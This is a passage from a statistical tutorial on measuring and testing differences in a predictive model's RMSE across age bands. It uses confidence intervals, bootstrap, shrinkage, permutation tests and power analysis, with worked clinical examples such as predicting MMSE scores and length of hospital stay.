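The last choice is whether to express a gap as a difference or a ratio. Barocas and colleagues describe a system that wrongly rejects 1% of one group and 10% of another, which is a difference of nine percentage points and a tenfold ratio. Ratios are easier to grasp, but they can make a tiny problem look large when both rates are close to zero. Giving each band's own score next to the gap lets the reader judge both the difference and the ratio.

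## How sample size limits what a band's error shows

A band's RMSE is calculated from the people who happened to be in the test set, so another sample of the same ages would give a different figure. *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators* (Ahn and Fessler, 2003) defines the standard error of an estimate as its standard deviation, which is how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For RMSE, the standard error depends on how many people are in the band and how often the model makes very large errors.

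### The standard error of RMSE

The derivation starts with the mean squared error, because MSE is a plain average of n squared residuals. The variance of an average is the variance of one item divided by n. For a squared residual, that variance depends on the kurtosis about zero:

k = (average of residual⁴) / (average of residual²)²

If every error has the same size, k is 1. For a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero it is 3, and it rises when a few errors are much larger than the rest. The variance of one squared residual is (k − 1) × MSE², so

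standard error of MSE = MSE × √((k − 1) / n)

A small change in a number changes its square root by about that amount divided by twice the root. For example, going from 100 to 102 moves the root from 10 to about 10.1. Dividing the standard error of MSE by twice the RMSE therefore gives

standard error of RMSE ≈ RMSE × √((k − 1) / (4n))

If the residuals are normal and centred on zero, this simplifies to RMSE / √(2n). *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) uses the same square-root step to work out how much a recommender system's RMSE varies because people's ratings are uncertain.

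A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The table gives that half-width as a share of the RMSE.

| People in the band | Half-width, k = 3 | Half-width, k = 9 | Exact interval, normal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±44% | ±88% | −30% to +75% |
| 50 | ±20% | ±39% | −16% to +24% |
| 200 | ±10% | ±20% | −9% to +11% |
| 1,000 | ±4% | ±9% | −4% to +5% |

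Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. Raising k from 3, its value for normally distributed errors, to 9 doubles the width, because √8 is twice √2. Ordinary data can have a k this high. For example, k is about 9 if one person in ten has errors just over three times as large as everyone else's.

The last column uses the chi-squared distribution, which is exact for the MSE when errors are normal and centred on zero. In a band of ten people, the plausible values extend much further above the estimate than below it, which the symmetric formula doesn't show. *Estimating the uncertainty in estimates of root mean square error of prediction* (Faber, 1999) discusses both approaches as ways to decide how large a test set should be. For a half-width of h, written as a fraction of the RMSE, the symmetric formula requires about 0.96 × (k − 1) / h² people. A half-width of 10%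 requires 192 people if k is 3 and 768 if k is 9.

In the memory-test example, the 80 people aged 65 or over had an RMSE of 9. If errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is about 7.6 to 10.4. The 600 youngest people had an RMSE of 4, with an interval of 3.8 to 4.2. The ten people aged 80 or over had an RMSE of 17.5, with an exact interval of roughly 12 to 31.

A small band often contains none of the rare people with huge errors, so a k estimated from that band alone tends to be too low and makes the RMSE look more precise than it is. A value from the whole test set is usually safer. A large mean error can make the RMSE more precise than the table suggests. In the brain-age test on people aged 65 to 82, most of the squared error came from a shared shift of 6.4 years, so k is about 2.1 if the spread around that shift is normal.

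The n in the formula also counts independent people, not records. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed 4,282 speech snippets that five commercial systems had transcribed. Only 105 people had recorded the snippets, and a system's errors on one person's snippets tend to be similar. When they averaged each speaker's errors first, the intervals became much wider, and the interaction between race and gender, which had p-values below 0.001 when calculated across snippets, was no longer significant. Likewise, 500 hospital admissions from 60 patients give far less information about an age band than 500 patients would.

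### The bootstrap interval

The bootstrap needs no formula and no value of k. It treats the people in the band as a stand-in for everyone of their age:

1. Keep the finished model and the band's n residuals fixed.
2. Draw n people from the band at random, putting each one back after the draw. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the RMSE of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually at least 1,000.
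5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining values span the 95% interval.

The model stays fixed when the interval is computed, so the interval leaves out training variance, the extra uncertainty from training the model on one sample of people rather than another.

The first memory-test example shows how the bootstrap goes wrong in a tiny band. The five people's squared residuals were 4, 16, 1, 64 and 1, so their RMSE was 4.1. About a third of all resamples leave out person D, who had the largest error, and the RMSE of those resamples can't exceed 4. No resample can have an RMSE above 8, the size of D's error. The bootstrap interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.5, whereas the exact interval for normal errors runs from 2.6 to 10.2. In a band of one person, every resample is identical, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

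Herlihy and colleagues tested how often bootstrap intervals miss the true score. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions of US diabetes patients as the full population, drew 20 samples of 5,000, and split each sample into 32 groups by age, race and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. When they ran the bootstrap separately within each group, the intervals contained the true score substantially less often than they should have. Intervals that combined the bootstrap variances of all the groups came close to the intended rate. The study covered six measures for yes-or-no predictions and did not test RMSE, which has the same small-sample problem.

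Sutariya and Petersen's meval toolbox avoids the bootstrap where a good formula exists. For accuracy and similar proportions, it uses the Wilson score interval. For AUROC, it uses DeLong's standard method, but switches to Newcombe's in groups of 50 or fewer, where DeLong's intervals are unreliable. When it bootstraps a measure such as AUROC in a small sample, it resamples people with and without the outcome separately, so that most resamples include both. It also handles any measure that is an average over people, such as MSE. Taking the square roots of the ends of an MSE interval gives an RMSE interval.

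### Nine children with appendicitis

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning-Predicted Length of Hospital Stay in Pediatric Appendicitis*, trained models to predict how many days a child with uncomplicated appendicitis would stay in hospital. They had records of 323 patients from a children's hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and kept 63 for testing. These are the results of their best random forest, which used only clinical predictors, with intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

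| Age band | Children | RMSE (days) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 | 23 | 1.57 | 0.74 to 2.22 |
| 10 to 14 | 31 | 1.64 | 0.90 to 2.30 |
| 15 or over | 9 | 1.95 | 0.66 to 2.75 |
| Everyone | 63 | 1.66 | 1.20 to 2.15 |

The RMSE is 24% higher in the oldest band than in the youngest. But the oldest band's interval contains both of the other intervals, so on these data the model could be much worse, equally good or much better for teenagers of 15 or over than for younger patients. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan rightly call the analysis exploratory.

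The interval for the oldest band is lopsided in the same way as the one in the five-person example, extending 1.29 days below the estimate but only 0.80 above it. The exact calculation for normal errors gives 1.3 to 3.6 days, so the true RMSE for this band could well be above the interval's upper limit of 2.75 days.

Large errors are common enough here to widen all the intervals. If the errors were normally distributed, the interval for all 63 children would be about ±17%, but the bootstrap gives ±29%, which corresponds to a k of about 6. The cause is the seven children who stayed six days or more, whose RMSE was 4.13 days and who account for about 69% of the squared error in the whole test set. Any band that includes these children will look bad. Replacing one well-predicted patient in the oldest band with a typical long-stay patient would raise its RMSE from 1.95 to about 2.4, and replacing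 a long-stay patient with a well-predicted one would lower it to about 1.4.

### Why small bands look best or worst by chance

Even if a model is equally accurate at every age, its measured RMSE will differ between bands. Suppose there are five bands of 50 people with the same true RMSE and normal errors. Each measured RMSE has a standard error of 10%. The highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart, so the best and worst bands will differ by about 23%. If the true RMSE is 5 points everywhere, a typical result would be 4.4 in the best band and 5.6 in the worst.

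The expected gap grows with the number of bands and shrinks with their size:

| People per band | 3 bands | 5 bands | 10 bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 37% | 51% | 68% |
| 50 | 17% | 23% | 31% |
| 200 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 5% | 7% |

A k of 9 roughly doubles these gaps.

Age bands are rarely equal in size, and the smallest band's measured error varies the most from sample to sample. If four bands have 500 people each and a fifth has 20, again all with the same true RMSE, the band of 20 will have either the best or the worst score in more than 80% of samples, compared with 40% if all five were the same size. The oldest band is often the smallest, so it will often have the best or worst score just because of its size.

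The worst band's RMSE will therefore tend to look too extreme, as do the errors of groups found by search. Checking whether a particular gap is larger than chance would produce requires a separate test of the difference.

### Borrowing strength from other bands

An ordinary band score uses only the people in that band. Statisticians can often get a more accurate estimate by pulling it towards the overall score, and pulling harder when the band is small. The usual formula is

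estimate = overall score + w × (band's score − overall score)

w = v / (v + s² / n)

where v is the variance of the true scores between bands and s² is the variance of the error measure from person to person. Suppose that the overall MAE is 4 points, the true band MAEs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and individual absolute errors have a standard deviation of 3. A band of ten people with a measured MAE of 8 has a w of 0.53, so its estimate becomes 6.1. If the band had 200 people, w would be 0.96 and the estimate 7.8. This is called shrinkage. It adds some bias to each estimate but removes more noise than that, as long as the bands really are somewhat alike.

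Herlihy and colleagues designed their structured regression for groups that combine several attributes. It treats each group's raw score as a noisy observation and fits one linear model to all of them. For the diabetes data, the model has an adjustment for each of four age bands, four racial groups and two sexes, and another for each of the 32 combinations. It also uses seven facts about each group, such as the average number of inpatient visits in the previous year. One sample of 5,000 contained only six Hispanic women aged 80 or over, but the estimate for them can also use data from other patients of that age, other Hispanic patients and other women.

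The fitting method, the lasso, keeps the estimates close to the raw scores, especially in large groups, but penalizes every adjustment. With no penalty it returns the raw scores, and with a very large one it gives every group the same score. Cross-validation selects a penalty between these extremes. In 20 samples, the estimates were substantially more accurate than the raw scores, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals contained the true score about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. They required a special bootstrap because ordinary intervals around shrunken estimates are too narrow.

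The empirical Bayes version of the formula above did about as well, as did the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks every group's estimate by the same proportion. Both methods are simpler, but they need enough groups, and the James–Stein version in the study does nothing when there are only three. Structured regression also loses much of its advantage when age is the only attribute, because the adjustment for "aged 80 or over" then applies to only one group and can't draw on data from related groups.

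*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) works towards the same goal with a different model. It assumes that each group's true error is the sum of a shift shared by all groups, an effect of age, an effect of sex, and an effect of the combination of age and sex, each with its own variance. If the age variance is large, the estimates keep most of the differences between ages and shrink the others. SureMap chooses the variances with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error of the shrunken scores without knowing the true scores. It doesn't need data set aside for tuning, which helps when data is scarce.

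Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by repeatedly drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the scores on all the data. SureMap was more accurate than the raw scores, James–Stein and structured regression on diabetes records and on income predictions by the language model Llama 3 70B. The gains were largest in small groups. On speech recognition, with nine age categories and three sex categories, SureMap was about as good as James–Stein.

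An evaluator with little data for an age band can also use results from other places that have tested the same model. In one study, researchers trained an income model on Californians and evaluated it by race, sex and age in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. Sharing summary scores among these places halved the estimation error for a typical state and increased it in only two. A hospital with few older patients could use another hospital's band scores without seeing any of its records.

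SureMap has two weaknesses when applied to RMSE by age, which its developers partly acknowledge. First, it assumes normally distributed noise, but squared errors have a long tail of large values. In the developers' test on MSE, it still performed well but no longer beat earlier methods. Second, it assumes that individual errors vary equally in every group. In the memory-test example, the MSE was 16 in the youngest band and 81 in the oldest. With normal errors, the squared residuals in the oldest band have about 26 times the variance of those in the youngest. Using a single shared variance would overstate the precision of the oldest band's score and shrink it too little. Applying the method to absolute errors would reduce both problems.

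Shrinkage makes groups look more alike, so Khodak and colleagues warn that the results can be too optimistic about fairness. Both methods also treat age bands as unordered labels, so they don't account for the fact that people aged 70 to 79 usually resemble those aged 60 to 69 more than those aged 18 to 29. A smooth curve of error against age uses this information.

### Using people whose outcomes are unknown

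A clinic may have predictions for thousands of patients but known outcomes for only a few. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, developed a method called SSME that uses both groups. It needs several models that predict the same outcome:

1. Collect every model's predicted probability for every patient.
2. Fit two overlapping clouds to these probabilities, one for patients with the outcome and one for patients without it. Known outcomes fix which cloud a patient belongs to. For everyone else, the method alternates between estimating the chance of belonging to each cloud and adjusting the clouds.
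3. Draw an outcome for each remaining patient according to that chance, calculate accuracy, AUROC or another measure, and average over many draws.

The researchers tested SSME on emergency records from the Boston area, with known outcomes for 20 patients and only predictions for 1,000 others. They compared its estimates for each group with the scores on a large held-out set. Averaged over four measures, SSME's error was smaller than that of estimates from the 20 known cases alone, by a factor of 2.4 for age groups, 2.6 for race and 5.3 for sex. For age, a simpler method that recalibrates each model's probabilities did almost as well, leaving 45% of the error from the known cases alone, compared with 42% for SSME. Across the main experiments, SSME's advantage fell from 5.6-fold with 20 known outcomes to 1.6-fold with 100.

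SSME works for yes-or-no outcomes and categories, so it cannot estimate the RMSE of a predicted blood pressure. It also assumes that patients with known outcomes are a random sample of all patients. That assumption would fail if doctors followed up only their sickest older patients. The researchers also fit one relationship between predictions and outcomes for everyone, then apply it within each group. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 20% at age 40 but 35% at age 80, the method may miss part of that difference, which is often what the evaluator wants to find.

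### Synthetic test data

Another approach is to fill the small bands with artificial people. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues train a generative model on the real test set, use it to generate many records from a small group, and evaluate the predictive model on those records. The generator learns how predictors and outcomes are related from the whole test set and applies this to the small group, so this method also borrows strength.

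They compared the results with scores on a much larger real dataset. For groups that combined two attributes, the average error in the estimated accuracy was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small real test set. To get intervals, they trained five or ten generators and used the spread of the resulting estimates. These intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true score more often. But they warn that the method may fail with only a handful of real cases.

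Later work supports that caution. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that a generator can match a dataset's overall statistics while distorting its small subgroups. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested an image classifier on 16,761 real and 16,761 synthetic slices. The AUROC was almost the same (0.9996 and 0.9985), but precision and F1 differed by roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures pool all subgroups. Within subgroups, the usefulness of synthetic images depended on the subgroup's size.

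An evaluator can check a generator on a band that has plenty of data. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) sets aside most of each group's real data as the reference and treats the remaining 20% as the small test set. It then compares the error of the small real set with that of a large synthetic set, both measured against the reference. If a generator fails this check for people in their sixties, there is little reason to trust it for people in their nineties, though passing does not guarantee that it will work for them. The number of synthetic people does not belong in the standard error formula. Ten thousand synthetic 90-year-olds based on ten real ones would give a half-width of about 1%, which would not reflect the uncertainty from having data on only ten real people.

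### When the sample is too small to decide

A band's result is inconclusive if its interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable errors. To apply this, the evaluator has to decide what counts as unacceptable before seeing the scores. Suppose a hospital would stop using the appendicitis model for any age band with an RMSE above 2.5 days. The intervals for the two younger bands end at 2.22 and 2.30, so the model passes for those bands, with some doubt because bootstrap intervals in small bands tend to end too low. The interval for patients aged 15 or over runs from 0.66 to 2.75, so their result is inconclusive.

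When intervals are wide, finding no significant difference between age bands doesn't show that their error rates are equal. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in the false negative rate, the share of readmitted patients that the model failed to flag. Most of the intervals were wide and overlapping, even after structured regression. The researchers concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

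Shrinkage and synthetic data can narrow an interval, but they do so by adding assumptions. If a question is open on the raw scores but appears settled after shrinkage, the answer depends on how alike the bands really are. Both figures are worth reporting, and a conclusion deserves caution if a small change in the method reverses it.

Often the only real remedy is to test more people. With a k of about 6, measuring the oldest band's RMSE to within 20% would take roughly 130 patients aged 15 or over. That band made up 9 of the 63 children in the test set, so a random test set would need about 900 children to include enough of them, nearly three times as many as in the entire study. Recruiting only older patients would require far fewer children. Merging the band with the 10 to 14 group gives a more stable RMSE of 1.71 for 40 children, but 31 of those 40 are under 15.

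## Testing whether the error differs between age bands

To check whether the error really differs between two age bands, an evaluator has to test both RMSEs together.

### The log-ratio test

The simplest test uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two RMSEs:

L = ln(RMSE₁ / RMSE₂)

If the two bands have the same RMSE, the ratio is 1 and L is 0. A ratio works better than a difference because the standard error of an RMSE, which is RMSE / √(2n) for normal residuals centred on zero, is proportional to the RMSE itself. Taking logarithms turns a relative error into an ordinary one. The two bands contain different people, so their variances add:

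variance of L = 1/(2n₁) + 1/(2n₂)

Dividing L by the square root of this variance gives a z-score, and a z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Ecologists use nearly the same formula. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* describes using the log ratio of two standard deviations to compare how much two groups vary. *Gender differences in individual variation in academic grades*, which compares the spread of girls' and boys' marks, has a variance term of 1/(2(n − 1)) for each group. The "minus 1" accounts for estimating each group's mean from the same people. RMSE measures distance from zero, so it doesn't need this adjustment.

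In the memory-test example, the 80 people aged 65 or over had an RMSE of 9 and the 600 youngest people had an RMSE of 4, which gives a z of 9.6. If the youngest group's RMSE had been 8, L would have been 0.118 with a standard error of 0.084. The z would then have been 1.4 and the p-value 0.16, so chance could easily have explained the gap.

If the residuals are not normal, each 1/(2n) becomes (k − 1)/(4n), where k is again the kurtosis. When k is 6, as in the appendicitis data, the standard error of L is about 1.6 times the value from the normal formula.

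### Bootstrap and permutation tests

A bootstrap version resamples each band separately, calculates L each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. If the interval excludes 0, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Like other bootstrap methods, it works less well in small bands.

A permutation test shuffles people between the bands instead:

1. Calculate L and divide it by its standard error, estimated from the residuals in the two bands.
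2. Pool the residuals from both bands and deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate L for the shuffled groups and divide it by their own standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose result is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Shuffling without dividing by the standard error (studentizing) tests whether the two bands have identical distributions of error, not just whether they have the same RMSE. Two bands can have the same RMSE but errors of different shapes, for example a bell curve in one and many tiny errors with a few huge ones in the other. Shuffling mixes the shapes, so L may vary more or less across shuffles than it would across real samples.

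DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, compared how often three tests wrongly find a difference in error rates between groups. They simulated two groups of 200 people and a classifier that missed 10% of positive cases in both. The only difference was that 80% of one group and 20% of the other were positive. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in 5% of runs. The plain permutation test did so in 12.2%, the bootstrap in 10.8%, and the studentized permutation test in 4.9%. They recommend the studentized test over the bootstrap. They did not simulate RMSE, but their algorithm accepts any measure, and Sutariya and Petersen built it into their toolbox.

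### How many people each band needs

Power is the chance that a test finds a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two bands of equal size n and normal residuals, the variance of L is 1/n, so the number needed per band is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)² = 7.85 / (ln r)²

where r is the true ratio of the RMSEs. The table also shows the numbers for residuals with larger extremes.

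| True difference in RMSE | People per band, k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 864 | 2,160 | 3,456 |
| 25% | 158 | 394 | 631 |
| 50% | 48 | 119 | 191 |

Few studies of clinical models have 864 people in their oldest band, so most cannot reliably detect a 10% difference.

Extra people in the other band help only up to a point. If the smaller band has 50 people, it alone contributes 1/100 to the variance of L, so the standard error can't fall below 0.1. These are the chances of detecting a difference when one band has 50 people and the residuals are normal:

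| People in the other band | 10% difference | 25% difference | 50% difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10% | 35% | 82% |
| 200 | 14% | 51% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 59% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 16% | 61% | 98% |

Even with a million younger people to compare with, the test would miss a 25% difference about four times in ten. The smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is 32%.

*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample size needed to detect a gap in error rates as a measure of a classifier's bias. By this measure, a classifier is less biased if detecting the gap takes more people. For example, one face recognition system correctly recognised 96.00% of Indian women and 96.11% of Indian men, a gap that would take more than 536,000 samples to detect.

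### Predicting a memory score from a drawing

*Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, July 2026) shows what these tests add. It describes a model that predicts a person's score on the MMSE, a 30-point test of thinking and memory. Two new Alzheimer's drugs are recommended for patients in certain score ranges, 22 to 30 for lecanemab and 20 to 30 for donanemab. A clinician needs 10 to 15 minutes to give the MMSE, as long as many primary care appointments.

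The model uses a three-minute tablet task called the Digital Clock and Recall. The person repeats three words, draws a clock from memory, copies another clock, and then tries to recall the words. The software records the pen strokes and the person's voice. Several of the researchers work for Linus Health, which makes the task. The first author, Ali Jannati, is the company's Director of Cognitive Science (Patient Care Online, 2026).

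The researchers trained a regression model on 70% of the 945 participants in Bio-Hermes-001, a US study of people with and without cognitive impairment. They started with age and 307 drawing and speech measurements, gave extra weight to people with low scores, and ended up with 15 predictors, including age. They tested the model on the other 30% and, without retraining it, on 238 people aged 50 to 90 from another study, Apheleia-001. Everyone in that study had worsening memory or thinking, as reported by themselves or a caregiver, and none scored 29 or 30 on the MMSE.

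In the tables, the first four columns come from the study, with its bootstrap intervals in brackets. The last two are calculated by splitting the RMSE into mean error and spread. A negative mean error means the model's predicted scores are too low on average.

Held-out test set (Bio-Hermes-001):

| Age band | People | RMSE | Mean error | SD of errors | Squared error due to mean error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
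| 60 to 69 | 103 | 2.11 (1.77 to 2.45) | +0.07 (−0.33 to 0.50) | 2.11 | under 1% |
| 70 to 79 | 135 | 2.43 (2.12 to 2.72) | +0.04 (−0.37 to 0.47) | 2.43 | under 1% |
| 80 to 89 | 44 | 3.07 (2.58 to 3.55) | −0.43 (−1.30 to 0.43) | 3.04 | 2% |
| Everyone | 282 | 2.43 (2.23 to 2.64) | −0.02 (−0.30 to 0.26) | 2.43 | under 1% |

External test set (Apheleia-001):

| Age band | People | RMSE | Mean error | SD of errors | Squared error due to mean error |
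| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 60 | 46 | 2.08 (1.68 to 2.45) | +0.24 (−0.37 to 0.83) | 2.07 | 1% |
| 60 to 69 | 83 | 2.25 (1.93 to 2.56) | −0.28 (−0.75 to 0.23) | 2.23 | 2% |
| 70 to 79 | 53 | 2.70 (2.24 to 3.16) | −1.26 (−1.91 to −0.62) | 2.39 | 22% |
| 80 to 89 | 56 | 3.34 (2.74 to 3.96) | −2.25 (−2.91 to −1.64) | 2.47 | 45% |
| Everyone | 238 | 2.62 (2.38 to 2.86) | −0.86 (−1.16 to −0.55) | 2.47 | 11% |

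In both datasets the RMSE rises with age, and it is about one and a half times as high in the oldest band as in the youngest. The researchers did not test this difference. The results below were calculated for this report from the published figures and compare ages 80 to 89 with the youngest band in each dataset.

| | Held-out test set | External test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of RMSEs (95% interval) | 1.45 (1.13 to 1.87), p = 0.003 | 1.61 (1.22 to 2.12), p = 0.0008 |
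| Ratio of the SDs of the errors | 1.44, p = 0.005 | 1.19, p = 0.21 |
| Difference in mean error | −0.50, p = 0.32 | −2.49, p < 0.0001 |

Chance alone would not easily produce either difference in RMSE. The test assumes normal residuals, but using standard errors from the published bootstrap intervals gives slightly stronger evidence that the errors differ.

The two gaps have different causes, though. In the external data, the model's predictions for people in their eighties are 2.25 points too low on average, and this shift accounts for 45% of their squared error. Their errors are only slightly more spread out than those of people under 60, so a correction for age might remove much of the gap. In the held-out data, the mean error is close to zero at every age and nearly all of the increase in error comes from greater spread, so adding a constant to the predictions would not help.

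A shift of 2.25 points matters for these drugs because an 85-year-old with a true score of 24 would typically get a prediction of just under 22 and seem to fall outside the recommended range for lecanemab.

Jannati and colleagues found significant differences in error only for sex and age, and only in the external data. They wrote that this scarcity "suggested that our predictions were fair". They also noticed that under-prediction grew at older ages, and they advise caution near the lower cut-offs and a standard MMSE for anyone whose predicted score is close to one of them. But their conclusion about fairness depends on which tests they ran, and they ran permutation tests for sex, race and ethnicity but not for the age bands.

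For age, they trained a version of the model without age as a predictor, which had a slightly lower RMSE on the held-out data (2.28 against 2.43). This shows that the model doesn't need age as an input, but not that it works equally well at every age. They also regressed the signed residuals on age and other characteristics. The regression detected the shift in the external data, with a t-statistic of −5.41 for age. It detected no significant effect of age in the held-out data, even though the RMSE there was 45% higher for the oldest people than for those in their sixties.

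The paper also reports an adjusted R² for these regressions of 0.14 on the held-out data and 0.005 on the external data. These figures are probably swapped, because an age effect that strong in a sample of 238 people means an R² of at least 0.11.

### Why a regression on signed errors misses spread

The slope of a line fitted to signed errors against age reflects only changes in the average error. Suppose four people aged 60 have errors of −2, −2, +2 and +2, and four people aged 85 have errors of −4, −4, +4 and +4. The RMSE doubles from 2 to 4, but the mean error is zero at both ages, so the line is flat.

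DiCiccio and colleagues simulated an extreme case using an attribute that they suggest could roughly represent age. They drew the attribute at random between almost 0 and 1 and divided random errors by its square, so people with low values had much larger errors than people with high values. Since positive and negative errors were equally likely, the attribute and the signed error were uncorrelated. A valid test for correlation detected one in 4.3% of runs, about the rate expected by chance, even though the size of the errors depended heavily on the attribute.

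An evaluator can test whether the size of the error changes with age by regressing the squared or absolute residuals on age. The Breusch–Pagan test does this with squared residuals. Because it is a single test that uses everyone's exact age, it avoids cut points and multiple comparisons. If the mean error also changes with age, the result will combine shift and spread. An evaluator who wants to separate the two should first subtract a smooth curve of mean error against age from the residuals.

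### Testing medians when the tail matters

The permutation tests in the MMSE study compared the groups' median absolute errors. The median is the middle value when a group's absolute errors are ranked by size, so unlike RMSE, it doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are.

Comparing men and women in the external data shows the consequence. The RMSE was 2.25 for 155 women and 3.19 for 83 men, and the model's predictions were too low by an average of 1.64 points for men and 0.45 for women. The difference in medians was exactly 0, with a p-value above 0.99. When the researchers compared mean absolute errors instead, the p-value was below 0.001. The log-ratio test on the RMSEs gives a p-value of 0.0003.

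Rounding probably made this worse. All the published differences in medians are whole or half points, which suggests that the researchers rounded the predictions to whole MMSE scores. If so, the median error could be 2 for both men and women even though many more men had errors of 5 or 6. A median test is reasonable for questions about the typical person, but it can't show that a model is equally safe for two groups if the harm comes from large errors.

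### Comparing several bands

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so testing more pairs of bands makes at least one false alarm more likely. If all the bands have the same true RMSE, the probability that at least one pair differs significantly is about 12% for three bands, 20% for four and 29% for five.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. The first p-value that misses its threshold and all those after it count as non-significant.

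The four bands in the external MMSE data make six pairs:

| Pair of bands | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 60 and 80 to 89 | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 60 to 69 and 80 to 89 | 0.0012 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Under 60 and 70 to 79 | 0.07 | 0.0125 | No |
| 70 to 79 and 80 to 89 | 0.12 | – | No |
| 60 to 69 and 70 to 79 | 0.14 | – | No |
| Under 60 and 60 to 69 | 0.55 | – | No |

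The oldest band still differs from the two youngest. In the held-out data, the gap between the oldest and youngest bands also remains statistically significant, even if all nine pairs from the two datasets are treated as one family of tests.

Comparing every pair becomes wasteful as the number of bands grows, since ten bands make 45 pairs. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with everyone outside it, which needs only ten tests. For people in their eighties in the external data, the RMSE is 3.34, against 2.35 for everyone else (p = 0.001). An evaluator who expects error to rise with age can also plan a single trend test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

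### Overlapping intervals

Readers often see that two confidence intervals overlap and conclude that there is no difference. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this as a common misreading, citing *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant difference because it adds standard errors that should be combined as squares. Two 95% intervals with the same standard error, SE, stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92 SE apart. But the standard error of the difference is only 1.41 SE, so a difference of 2.77 SE is already significant. For example, if two bands of 100 people have RMSEs of 4 and 5, their intervals run from about 3.5 to 4.6 and from 4.4 to 5.7. These overlap, but the log-ratio test gives a p-value of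 0.026. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, at least before any correction for multiple tests.

### An interval that could never include zero

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Development and interpretation of a machine learning model*, predicted the body mass index of 1,827 Chinese high school students one year ahead. They held back a fifth of the students for testing and compared the RMSE between groups, using bootstrap intervals for the differences.

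| Groups compared | RMSE in each group | Second minus first | Published difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boys and girls | 1.197 and 1.217 | +0.020 | 0.088 (0.004 to 0.239) |
| Ages 14 to 15 and 16 to 17 | 1.226 and 1.169 | −0.057 | 0.102 (0.003 to 0.273) |
| Normal weight and overweight or obese | 0.979 and 1.658 | +0.679 | 0.682 (0.473 to 0.895) |

The interval for age excludes zero, which would normally mean a significant difference, but the researchers' permutation test gave a p-value above 0.05. The labels are also puzzling. The table defines the difference as older minus younger, which should be negative, since the model was slightly more accurate for the older students.

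The figures make sense if the researchers took the absolute value of the difference in each bootstrap sample. An absolute difference is never negative, so the lower end of its interval will be above zero even if the two groups are identical. Random variation also makes the average absolute difference larger than the true one. The published intervals for the two age groups imply a standard error of about 0.11 for the signed difference. Under a normal approximation, the average absolute difference would then be 0.10 for age and 0.09 for sex, which matches the published values.

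The signed interval for age would run from about −0.28 to +0.16, which includes zero and so agrees with the permutation test. Taking absolute values hardly changes the interval for the weight categories, because the gap is large enough that almost every resample has the same sign. A quick check for this problem is to subtract the two RMSEs by hand and see whether the published difference matches in sign and size.

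### A non-significant result does not show equality

As the diabetes data showed, a test may find no significant difference only because the groups were too small. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit may also miss a gap because it looked at the wrong features, and that its output then looks the same as when there is no gap. They audited synthetic patients, covering 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping people. The number of diseases in which a grouping had a significant gap was only loosely related to the size of the gap (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one that the sample could reliably detect.

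In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease*, the model was right about all four patients aged 40 or over, but the researchers declined to draw any conclusion about fairness from so few. In the external MMSE data, comparing people under 60 with those aged 60 to 69 gave a p-value of 0.55. This doesn't show that the error is the same in both bands, because the 95% interval for the ratio of their RMSEs runs from 0.84 to 1.40. The error in the older band could be anywhere from 16% lower to 40% higher.

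### Equivalence margins

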